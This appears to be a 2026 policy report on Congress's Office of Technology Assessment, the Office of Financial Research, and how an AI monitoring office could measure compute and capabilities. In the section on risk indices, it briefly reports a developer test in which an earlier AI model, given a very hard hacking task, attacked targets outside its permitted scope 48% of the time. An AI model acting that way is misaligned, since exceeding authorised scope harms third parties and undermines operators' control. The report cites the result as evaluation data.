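The whole process took 18 months on average, and a report could run to hundreds of pages. OTA described the options and their likely consequences but didn't recommend one, so members of Congress who disagreed about what to do could use the same report.

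It is hard to tell how much difference OTA's reports made. In February 1989 OTA published *Safer Skies with TCAS*, about equipment that warns pilots when another aircraft is too close. *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from Ralph Nader's Center for Study of Responsive Law, credits the report with leading Congress to update an earlier law on installing the equipment in airliners. That is plausible, because the report dealt with a specific law already in force. The fact sheet also links a 1994 study of smoke from Kuwait's oil fires to a 1998 bill for Gulf War veterans, but many other things could have persuaded Congress to act in those four years.

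### The missile defence paper

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles that critics called "Star Wars". The following year OTA published a background paper on using beam weapons in space against missiles, written by Ashton Carter, who later became President Obama's defence secretary. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in Congress, said in 2016 that OTA's staff could see the shield would not perform as promised and had simply said so.

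The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned its technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review it. They praised Carter's work and told him not to withdraw the paper, and Gibbons refused the Pentagon's request.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked both the paper and the review. It said the three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence and that some OTA staff had put discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis. It also accused OTA of disclosing highly sensitive information. But in the same publication, Heritage said OTA's quality controls were as careful as those of GAO and the Congressional Budget Office. Heritage was most concerned about work that OTA's board had neither requested nor reviewed. If Republicans on the board had approved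 the missile study in advance, critics would have had more difficulty presenting it as the staff's own campaign.

The Federation of American Scientists sees Gibbons's refusal in the dispute as the test OTA had to pass to earn trust, and notes that by 1988 the Associated Press was calling OTA a "nonpartisan player" in a headline. But in April of that year, after OTA had published more reports on the missile shield, Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, told the Senate that OTA was "obsessed" with proving the shield wrongheaded and dangerous. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reports that Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked at OTA, thinks this highly visible work was part of the reason the office got into trouble in 1995.

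### How Congress closed it

In the 1994 elections Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut its committee staff by a third. According to *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020), the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to abolish a congressional agency so that Republicans would have the moral authority to make deeper cuts in the executive branch. OTA was the easiest to remove because it cost less than 1% of the legislative branch's budget and mainly served committees that were facing cuts themselves. The House did not formally appoint its members to OTA's board that year.

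Some Republicans tried to save OTA's work. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving OTA to CRS, cutting 50 of its 190 jobs and reducing its budget from $22 million to $15 million. The idea had considerable support in the House, but the Librarian of Congress, whose library includes CRS, fought it. The move might have cut into the library's own budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee also objected, saying that OTA and CRS worked so differently that a merger would substantially harm CRS.

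Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* that House and Senate negotiators agreed on 27 July 1995 to disband OTA. President Clinton vetoed the bill in October because Congress was funding itself before it had funded the rest of the government, not because of OTA. An identical bill became law on 19 November, with $3.6 million to wind up OTA's work.

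Congress never repealed the 1972 act. The provisions for OTA's board, powers and study requests are still law, so Congress could restart the office by funding it. A law can protect an office from interference without guaranteeing its funding. The EIA has a milder form of this problem, since its legal powers are intact but it has lost about a third of its staff.

### Weighing the reasons for closing it

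The money saved was too small to explain the decision to close OTA. In April 1995 a Heritage representative told a congressional spending hearing that OTA did "good work and useful work", but argued for abolishing it. Ron Packard, who was in charge of the House bill, told the House that OTA had done a good job. Graves and Schuman conclude that the symbolic value of the cut mattered far more than resentment over missile defence or suspicions of bias. They want Congress to rebuild this kind of expertise, so they have a reason to play down complaints about OTA's work, but what its opponents said at the time supports their conclusion.

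OTA's slowness was a more serious problem. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. CRS found no systematic data on how long reports took, though several accounts give 18 months or more. OTA did give briefings and testimony during its studies, and in its early years critics had complained that it produced too many short analyses. For AI, 18 months would usually be too long. A study of AI agents begun in mid-2025 would appear about now, and many of the models it examined would be out of date.

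Technology assessment can be faster. Germany kept its parliamentary equivalent of OTA, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

Packard's main argument was that OTA duplicated the work of CRS and GAO. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had sat on OTA's board since 1987, replied that only 4% of GAO's staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, compared with 58% of OTA's. Better evidence against duplication is that GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until November 2002, after Congress had told it to try one as a pilot project. Congress could not easily get such assessments elsewhere after OTA closed, though it managed without them for seven years.

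Republicans had some reason to suspect OTA of bias even if its reports were accurate. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence until 1995, so every House committee chair who had requested a study before then was a Democrat, and a sound report can still help the party that chose its subject. Gibbons may have added to the suspicion by leaving OTA to become President Clinton's science adviser. A year later, Reppert's *Internal Problems Confront OTA* described the office as struggling with reorganisation and a tighter budget. But Grassley, who had seen OTA's work from the inside for eight years, called its analyses credible.

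Even a balanced board can't make every choice neutral. Richard Sclove argued in a 2010 report for the Wilson Center, a research institute, that OTA sometimes gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because any assessment depends on judgements about which effects matter. An AI monitoring office would make such judgements when it decided whether to count jobs, electricity or security incidents. A statistical agency makes them too, but usually once for each data series rather than for each report.

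### Where Congress gets technical advice now

Representative Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, said that closing OTA had made Congress "ever more dependent on lobbyists for information" (Rep. Sean Casten (2019)). It is hard to show that this dependence grew, because there is no good measure of it before and after 1995, and Bartlett was already complaining about self-interested experts in 1963. After OTA closed, Congress ordered more studies from the National Academies, private non-profit bodies that advise the government, but the number soon fell back to its earlier level. OTA also relied heavily on outsiders, but its staff compared what the outsiders told them and answered to both parties for the result.

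AI companies are well placed to fill that gap. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than OTA's last full budget in today's money, though some of it went on matters other than AI. The companies also brief members and their staff directly, and few people in Congress have the technical knowledge to notice what a briefing leaves out. Samuel Hammond of the think tank FAI says that staff come to him with no instructions except that their boss wants to do something on AI.

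The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the quickest official source of help for Congress. Its analysts answer individual members' questions and write short briefings, mostly from existing research. They have less time for original work because congressional offices also ask them to help with constituents' requests. Political pressure can affect CRS too. In 2012 it withdrew a study that found no link between tax cuts for the highest earners and economic growth, after Senate Republicans objected. OTA's director, John Gibbons, had refused a Pentagon demand to withdraw a report in 1984.

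GAO comes closest to replacing OTA. In 2001, Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot, which became its first technology assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control technology, and GAO and congressional staff agreed that it would cover biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition. The National Academies helped GAO convene two meetings, where 35 outside experts gave advice. Congress had asked for results by 15 June 2002, and GAO published the report in November. That was fairly fast by OTA's standards, but GAO published only 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020.

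In 2019 GAO created a larger team for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. GAO published nearly 40 technology assessments between 2019 and September 2025. It also produces two-page explainers, including one on AI agents, and an annual report on emerging technologies. These products address the complaint about speed better than OTA's long studies did. A two-page explainer can help a member of Congress prepare for a hearing, but it can't settle a dispute over whether an AI developer's safety tests are reliable.

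The team has other duties, including auditing federal science programmes. The National Academy of Public Administration reported in 2019 that several people it consulted feared assessments would not get enough staff time. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

Fellows give some offices their own expert. TechCongress places technologists with individual members, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. FAI trains people who already work for conservative politicians, and helps run a network that takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. A fellow can suggest a question for a member to ask at a hearing the next morning, which OTA seldom did. But a fellow works for one office, so members on opposite sides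 of an argument don't get the same analysis. Some critics also say too many fellowships have links to the technology industry.

Think tanks have skilled staff and work quickly, but they choose what to study, and most have views about what Congress should do. The main proposals for an AI monitoring office come from such groups, and no neutral body in Congress has yet compared the proposals' costs and methods.

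### The fight over GAO's budget

GAO's technology team is a small part of the agency, and its future depends on that of GAO as a whole, which has made enemies over issues unrelated to technology. GAO audits the executive branch and has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws. The White House budget office says GAO has no authority over the administration.

In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee's bill for fiscal 2026 would have cut GAO's budget by 49%, while the Senate's version kept it flat (First Branch Forecast's *Leg Branch Bill Advances in Senate*). Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, warned the House that GAO would lose 63% of its staff. He said it would immediately stop all work requested by committees and move those staff to work required by law. It would also end technical assistance and cut back its science and technology team.

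Congress did not enact the cut. Roll Call's *GAO, Library of Congress avoid cuts in Legislative Branch bill* (2025) reported that the bill senators unveiled in November kept GAO's funding flat. The law that ended the government shutdown on 12 November funded the legislative branch for the year and raised its total budget by 5.6%, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The House committee tried again to cut GAO's budget for fiscal 2027, this time by 25%. Its Democratic members said this would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Legislative Branch Summary*). Senate Republicans proposed an increase of nearly 6%, to $860 million (Heller 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). At the start of December the two chambers had not agreed, and temporary funding was due to run out on the 11th.

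Dodaro has since retired and GAO has no permanent head. In November the president chose Eric Ueland for the post, a senior official in the White House budget office, which GAO audits (Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). A Senate committee approved the nomination by 1 December. But Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who has twice sponsored bills to revive OTA, is preventing the Senate from confirming Ueland in a single vote with other nominees, according to Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*. A president can't simply appoint a friendly head of GAO, but still has some influence over the agency even though it belongs to Congress.

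### Attempts to bring OTA back

Members of Congress have introduced bills or budget amendments to revive OTA or build something like it in most Congresses since 2001. The table lists some of the main attempts.

| Date | Proposal | Money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | Technology assessment centre inside GAO | $30 million | House voted it down |
| 2019 | Funding for OTA in the House's spending bill | $6 million | Left out of the final law |
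| May 2025 | Request from 34 House Democrats | $6 million | OTA remains unfunded |
| October 2026 | Bill for a Congressional Office of Technology (H.R. 10946) | Not specified | No vote by early December |
| November 2026 | Letter from a coalition of policy groups and experts | $20 million | No decision by early December |

The 2019 attempt to revive OTA failed largely because of a review that Congress had ordered, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020). The review, by the National Academy of Public Administration, recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small science adviser's office. It did not assess whether to revive OTA, because Congress had spent years building up GAO instead, and it also considered that Congress had never agreed to reopen OTA. Casten questioned whether the review should have considered the politics.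 His objection seems fair, because Congress had asked for advice on what it needed and the answer was based partly on a guess about what it would accept.

Support for reviving the office then shrank. Representative Mark Takano's bill had 51 co-sponsors in the Congress of 2019–2020, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after. His new bill, introduced on 29 October 2026, has four co-sponsors, including Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also co-wrote a draft law on advanced AI models. Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) presents AI as one of the main reasons for the bill. The current Congress ends in early January, and if the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

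*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS. The deadline addresses OTA's worst fault, its slowness, but two weeks is too short for original research or a serious outside review. If the office spent most of its time on quick answers, critics could again say it duplicated CRS. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or companies for up to a year. An engineer who expected to return to an AI developer would have a conflict of interest when judging that developer's claims.

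The coalition asks Congress to fund OTA under the existing law while improving that law. The signatories include the heads of FAI and the Federation of American Scientists, who disagree about how to govern technology but agree that Congress needs its own experts. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026) puts OTA's last full-year budget at $48 million in today's dollars, so $20 million would pay for a start but not a full replacement. Zach Graves, who now runs FAI, has estimated that an equivalent office would cost closer to $100 million a year. The $6 million that Democrats requested in 2025 would have paid for very little by either measure.

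### Who has to value the work

The Federation of American Scientists argues that OTA closed because too few members of Congress used it. OTA had more requests than it could handle, but they came through committee chairs, and all the House chairs were new when the House changed hands in 1995. Several hundred other members had never been able to request a study, so they had less to lose if the office closed. People who knew OTA respected it, including some influential Republicans, but too few members had a reason to defend it.

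The Congressional Budget Office, which Congress created in 1974, survived the cuts that ended OTA. Its findings also anger politicians, but the law requires it to estimate the cost of most bills that committees approve, so members would notice its absence the next time they wanted to pass one. OTA had no regular task that Congress needed it to finish. Under his plan for GAO, Dodaro would likewise have cut committee requests before work that the law required.

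When an office publishes a routine data series, people who use the monthly figure notice immediately if it is missing, whereas hardly anyone notices that a report was never written. A regular series also gives opponents less reason to complain about the choice of subject. OTA published on missile defence during a political fight over it, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the unemployment rate every month regardless of political disputes.

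Publishing regularly doesn't protect an agency by itself. The government dismissed almost all the staff of the National Center for Education Statistics even though it produced regular figures. The BLS commissioner lost her job over the jobs report, one of the most widely used statistics in the world. When the EIA made cuts, it kept the weekly gas figures that traders rely on and dropped or delayed more specialised reports. The strongest protection seems to come from users who can't do their work without the next figure and who have influence with both parties.

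An AI monitoring office would have few such users when it opened. Congressional budget analysts might come to rely on its figures for AI investment, but only after it had published them consistently for several years. Until then, the office would need supporters among ordinary members of both parties, because a single election could replace every committee chair who had asked for its help.

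## The Office of Financial Research: a monitoring office created after a crisis

Congress created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) inside the Treasury Department in July 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. OFR has an income that doesn't depend on annual spending bills, which OTA lacked, and it can require companies to report data regularly. Finance, like AI, changes quickly, and its largest firms keep most of their dealings secret.

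### What regulators couldn't see in 2008

Trouble at Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG made the crisis much worse, and none of them was an ordinary bank. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* explains that officials found they had too little information, especially about firms outside the traditional, closely regulated banking system. Each regulator watched its own part of the industry, so nobody could see how firms in different parts were exposed to one another.

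Suppose an investment fund borrows $1 billion from each of five lenders, which answer to three different regulators. Each lender knows about its own loan and may consider it small. No regulator knows that the fund owes $5 billion in total, or that all five lenders could lose money at once if the fund fails.

Congress set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the financial regulators under the Treasury secretary. It created OFR to supply the council with data and research. GAO's *Financial Stability* (2012) warned that the council's task was inherently difficult, because risks develop differently from one crisis to the next. An AI monitoring office would also have to choose its data before anyone knew which figures would matter.

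### Powers and funding

The president appoints OFR's director for a six-year term with the Senate's consent. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the director has "sole discretion" in how the office carries out its duties, but must consult the Treasury secretary on its budget and staff numbers. The law doesn't restrict the president's reasons for dismissing the director, but it does bar officials from requiring the director to submit congressional testimony for advance review. According to CRS's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), Congress rarely asked for that testimony between 2011 and 2024, so this protection has seldom mattered.

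OFR can require regular reports from any financial company to assess threats to the financial system. The director can subpoena data after finding in writing that the office needs the data and has coordinated with the company's regulator. A court can punish a refusal as contempt. Before demanding a new report from a regulated company, OFR must use data that regulators already hold whenever possible.

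The U.S. Code also requires OFR to share its data with the council's member agencies when they need it for regulation. A bank that answers OFR therefore has less protection than a company that answers under a CIPSEA pledge. Outsiders need the council's permission to see the data, and OFR may not publish confidential business information.

The Federal Reserve paid for OFR's first two years. Since then, large bank holding companies have paid fees that cover its costs. The fees originally applied to companies with at least $50 billion in assets, but Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Under the U.S. Code, the fees don't count as government money. OFR therefore needs no annual appropriation, and the White House budget office can't control its spending by releasing the money in stages.

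### A common identifier for companies

Before OFR could add up a company's debts, it had to know which records referred to that company. One bank might list a borrower as "Northgate Capital" and another as "Northgate Cap. (UK)", leaving an analyst unsure whether both names referred to the same business. The legal entity identifier is a unique code for a party to financial transactions, linked to that party's basic details.

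OFR's *Press Releases* record the early steps. In November 2010, four months after the act, OFR said it planned to require the code in data reported to it if a universal version existed by 15 July 2011. None existed by that date. A standards body had written a technical specification, but OFR thought regulators and companies still needed to reach more international agreement. By January 2013, an international committee chaired by OFR's chief counsel, Matthew Reed, was overseeing the launch.

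Issuers had assigned about 3.08 million codes worldwide by the end of fiscal 2025, up from 1.97 million four years earlier, according to OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal 2027. OFR was not solely responsible for this growth, because other regulators also encouraged companies to use the codes. The system no longer depends on OFR, since private organisations issue the codes and the international committee would mainly need a new chair if Congress closed the office.

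An AI monitoring office could assign similar codes to developers, models and data centres. If a cloud company reported renting machines to a developer, and the developer reported using them, the codes would help the office avoid counting the same compute twice.

### Counting short-term loans

OFR's main data collection covers repurchase agreements, or repos, which are short-term loans structured as sales. A hedge fund might sell a lender $100 million of government bonds for $98 million and agree to buy them back the next day for slightly more. If the lender won't renew the deal, the fund must quickly find $98 million or lose the bonds. When many lenders cut their lending at once, borrowers may have to sell assets at the same time, which pushes prices down.

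Some repos go through a clearing house, which stands between borrower and lender and takes on the risk that either fails to pay. In others, the two sides deal directly, with no clearing house or outside custodian to keep a central record. The table shows how long OFR took to collect data on each kind.

| Step | Repos through a clearing house | Direct repos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OFR proposed a rule | July 2018 | January 2023 |
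| OFR adopted the rule | February 2019 | May 2024 |
| First data published or known to be useful | September 2020 | April 2025 |
| Time since the proposal | 26 months | About 27 months |
| Time since the Dodd-Frank Act | Just over 10 years | Almost 15 years |

The rulemaking and collection took a little over two years each time, about as long as the EIA expects its data centre survey to take. Most of the delay came before OFR proposed anything. Part of the difficulty, according to GAO's *Financial Stability* (2013), was that OFR had to build a research organisation while meeting short-term demands. Dodd-Frank required OFR to collect data on financial transactions but let the director choose the schedule.

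In June 2022, OFR tested the direct repo collection with nine volunteer firms, which shared three days of data, according to OFR's *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo* (2022). The final rule requires daily reports from brokers, dealers and other financial companies with large exposures. Some companies had until 30 June 2025 to start reporting, and OFR gave a limited waiver to certain firms in that group three days before the deadline.

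In December 2022, OFR (2022) put the direct market at more than $2 trillion. The compulsory reports showed about $5 trillion, according to OFR's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). Some of the difference may be growth since 2022, and the Federal Reserve had estimated $4.6 trillion, according to Brookings. But the new data also show what borrowers pledge and for how long, which regulators could not have learned reliably from nine volunteers. Crane Data, summarising an OFR paper, reports that $1.3 trillion of the loans were backed by foreign government bonds, which borrowers don't use in the other parts of the market covered.

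### Slow appointments and the asset management study

The Senate confirmed OFR's first director, Richard Berner, on 1 January 2013, almost two and a half years after the act. He had been helping to set up the office as a Treasury adviser since April 2011. He left at the end of 2017. His successor, Dino Falaschetti, took office in June 2019 and left in 2022. The Senate never confirmed President Biden's nominee, Ron Borzekowski. By November 2025, OFR had been without a confirmed director for about half its existence, and no director had served a full six-year term.

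OFR also became involved in a fight over regulation. In September 2013 it delivered a study of how asset managers, which invest other people's money, might create or spread financial stress. The council had asked for the study while deciding which companies outside banking needed stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. Asset managers had a strong reason to contest its conclusions, which could lead to new rules for them. CRS says that resistance, reportedly from the industry and the Securities and Exchange Commission, stopped the council's effort early.

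The outcome doesn't show that OFR's analysis was wrong. An AI monitoring office would face similar opposition from developers if it published a study of dangerous models, even a sound one, while Congress was writing a licensing law.

A warning may also have little effect. The oversight council's 2022 annual report discussed the risk that rising interest rates posed to banks. CRS notes that regulators took no public action until the following spring, when three of the four largest bank failures in American history occurred, largely because of that risk.

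### The cuts and the attempt to defund it

OFR's size has changed with the preferences of the Treasury secretary. In August 2018, during the first Trump administration, OFR told 40 employees they would lose their jobs, as part of a plan to cut its budget by 25% to about $76 million (Competition Policy International's *Trump Administration Shrinks Finance Watchdog*). It grew again under Biden. The table uses OFR's budget figures, which count full-time posts averaged over each year.

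| Fiscal year | Full-time posts | Spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 111 | $70.5 million |
| 2024 | 162 | $119.1 million |
| 2025 | 189 | $100.5 million |
| 2026 (estimate) | 72 | $85.5 million |
| 2027 (estimate) | 72 | $62.0 million |

The workforce fell by 47% during 2025, which the average for that year does not show. The estimate for 2026 includes about $23.5 million in one-off costs such as severance pay, so the smaller office would normally cost about $62 million a year.

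In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have limited the combined annual fees for OFR and the council to about $16 million, compared with about $124 million that year. The limit matched the council's recent average budget, so OFR could have received money only if the council took less than usual. The Senate can pass this kind of bill with a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Its parliamentarian ruled that the bill could not include the OFR provision, and the final law left it out.

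Supporters of closing OFR said it duplicated other agencies' work. More than 50 former officials and academics, including the former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, replied in a letter that cutting it severely would be a mistake. CRS finds that OFR's research resembles work by academics and the Federal Reserve, and that others could reproduce many of its risk measures. But if OFR closed, another agency would have to take over its direct collection of repo data, and might not have the legal power to do so.

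The planned cuts fall more heavily on OFR's Data Center, whose work would be harder to find elsewhere than that of its Research and Analysis Center. Preliminary figures from OFR show the Data Center shrinking from 29 posts to 10 and the research center from 40 to 24. Contractors and software may replace some of the data staff.

### Its present status

OFR still exists, and its budget request for fiscal 2027 doesn't propose abolishing it. It published its annual report in November 2025 and a summary of that report, *Calm Markets and Underlying Risks* (2026), in March. It has kept most of its public risk monitors, though in fiscal 2025 it shut down a shared computing platform for regulators that it had launched in 2023.

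Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reported in March that OFR had about 100 employees, down from 196 when Trump's second term began. It also reported that OFR planned to reach 70 through layoffs due by mid-May. Lincoln Foran, who had recently joined, was serving as director. OFR does not appear to have published a later staff count showing whether it reached its target.

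The officials in charge say the aim is efficiency. A current employee told Government Executive that the administration doesn't want anyone pointing out risks, and the publication reported that the administration had worked to limit what OFR published. The Treasury didn't respond. The employee's view of the motive is hard to verify, but CRS's *Financial Stability and Economic Growth* (2026) also describes a change of policy. Under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the council has emphasised growth through lighter regulation, and as of February it had released no separate reports on financial stability topics.

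Saving taxpayers' money is a weak explanation, because banks pay for OFR. The Congressional Budget Office did estimate that the House provision would have reduced the deficit by $292 million over ten years, but part of that would have come from moving money OFR had already collected into the government's general fund.

### How much protection fees and subpoenas gave

Fee funding probably helped OFR survive, because opponents couldn't close it by leaving it out of a spending bill, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment. They had to change the law instead. The House voted to eliminate OFR in 2017, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced bills to do so in 2019, 2021 and 2023, but none of these efforts succeeded.

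But fee funding protected OFR's staff less than annual appropriations protected staff at the EIA and BLS. OFR lost about half its workforce in little more than a year, compared with about a third at the EIA and a fifth at BLS over two years. An appropriation at least records how much Congress wants an agency to spend, although an administration may spend less, as happened at the education statistics centre. No comparable figure exists for OFR. By law, the Treasury secretary is only consulted on OFR's budget, but the secretary can have far more influence when the president can dismiss the director or leave the office without a confirmed one.

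Subpoena power didn't protect OFR's budget either, but OFR's legal powers to demand information mattered because they let it require daily reports on a market that regulators had very little data on.

OFR was cut even though its data was useful. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses that data, among other sources, to calculate a benchmark interest rate that replaced the discredited LIBOR benchmark. Banks need the new rate, but the clearing house could supply the same repo data directly, so they don't necessarily need OFR.

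### What an AI office could copy

Congress could use fees to fund an AI monitoring office. If six frontier developers shared a budget of $62 million equally, each would pay a little over $10 million a year. The developers should have no say over the amount, because companies that pay an office's full costs save money whenever it shrinks. Congress could also set a minimum budget and staff. Congress.wiki's *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act* (2026) describes a bill, introduced by Representative Bill Foster in January 2026, that would set both minimums for OFR and give its director sole control of its budget and staff. The bill had not advanced further when that summary appeared.

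Congress could give an AI office OFR's freedom to set salaries outside the main federal pay scale. OFR spent about $208,000 on pay per full-time post in fiscal 2025, above that scale's cap. Dodd-Frank also calls for rules that generally bar staff who have seen confidential company data from working for or advising a financial company for a year. A similar rule would reassure developers that an analyst couldn't take their figures straight to a competitor, but it would make recruitment harder.

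OFR's data-sharing rule would be riskier to copy, because developers would answer more cautiously if a regulator could see their replies. OFR can partly manage this problem because a repo has two parties, and the other party's records may expose a false report. An AI office could check what a developer reports about its rented compute against the cloud company's records, but it would have no second record of the developer's internal test results.

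Congress could avoid repeating OFR's longest delay by naming the first few figures it wants the AI office to publish and setting a deadline. Judging by OFR's repo rules, two years would be demanding but realistic if the office had staff and a confirmed head at the start.

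## Applying statistical methods to AI developers and AI capabilities

An AI monitoring office could count some things in units nearly as good as the barrel of oil, but it would have no comparable unit for how capable AI models are becoming, which interests its supporters most.

### What an office could count

Companies already record electricity, chips, spending, users and staff in units that mean roughly the same thing everywhere, but there is no agreed unit for capability, autonomy (how much a model can do without human help) or risk.

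| Quantity | Unit | Main difficulty | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours | Buildings with several uses | Utility meters |
| Chips | Number of each type | Owner and renter may both count the same chip | Sales records |
| Spending | Dollars | Suppliers that also invest in their customers | Audited accounts |
| Users | People active in a month | People with several accounts; automated use | Payment records |
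| Staff | Full-time posts | Contractors | Payroll tax records |
| Capability | None agreed | Tests wear out | Independent testing |
| Autonomy | None agreed | Depends on the tools a model has | Independent testing |
| Risk | None agreed | Depends on safeguards and users | Incident reports |

The office should start with chips, electricity and spending, because it could settle the definitions once and then collect the same figures for years. But these figures measure the inputs to AI development, not the capabilities that result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, though its results for different families of models range from no fall to fiftyfold. If the central estimate is right, a developer could train a much better model with the same compute as last year, and the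 office's figures wouldn't show the improvement.

An official index of risk would probably do more harm than good. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a new model, describes a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible hacking task would attack something outside its permitted target. The company's previous model did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour in one test. The office could publish such results next to a count of reported incidents and let readers judge the risk. Some would judge it badly, but setting the weights in an index would involve the same judgements, and readers would find them harder to see.

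### Tests that wear out

Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models all score about the same, the benchmark is saturated and can't show which of them is better.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on each of 60 language benchmarks with the expected error in that gap. It treated large tests as less precise than textbook statistics would, counting 10,000 questions as 100. If the best model scored 92% on such a test and the fifth-best 90%, the expected error would be about 4 points, twice the gap, and the benchmark would count as highly saturated. If the fifth-best scored 80%, the gap would be 12 points and the benchmark would not count as highly saturated.

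By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old. Larger tests and tests written by experts were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to settle whether privacy helps.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was useful for measuring the best AI models for about 14 months. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. The EIA will need more time than that 14-month period to get Form EIA-872 approved.

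The series has breaks between the two scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI let models read and write ten times as much text per problem. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. The corrections affected too few problems to explain most of the rise, but an official statistician would still have had to mark at least two breaks in 14 months.

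Test questions can also leak into the data that companies use to train models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, so Epoch AI withheld the other 20 to check for leakage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model solved 25% of the problems the company could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Leakage would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference could be due to chance.

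SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs taken from public code, had clear leakage. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it that February. For some tasks, every leading model it tested could recall the original repair or the exact details of the problem. Engineers also examined 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

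OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a score of 80.3% includes some passes on broken tasks, perhaps because their tests accept incomplete repairs.

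The best protection against leaked test questions is a steady supply of new ones. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on two versions of ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model scored 100% on the original and 39% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months. But the newer flaws may just have been harder to exploit. Whenever an office changed the questions, it would have to work out how much of any change in scores came from the models rather than the new questions.

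### One model, two scores

A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it remembers. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, models play unfamiliar games and have to work out the rules. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that was adapted to OpenAI's models and preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

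The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, says a standard setup makes comparisons fair. OpenAI replies that every benchmark measures the setup as well as the model. The office should publish scores from both a standard setup and one adapted to each model, as ARC Prize does. The standard score is better for comparing companies, and the adapted score is closer to what a customer could get from the model. Finding a good setup for every model would take time and money, and someone might always find a better one later.

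### Joining old tests to new ones

Price statisticians have a similar problem when products disappear from shops. Suppose a shop is about to replace a $20 kettle with a better one at $25. If statisticians record both prices in the same month, they can treat the $5 difference as the value of the improvement and track the new kettle's price from then on. If that price later rises to $27.50, the index rises by 10%, as if the old kettle had gone from $20 to $22.

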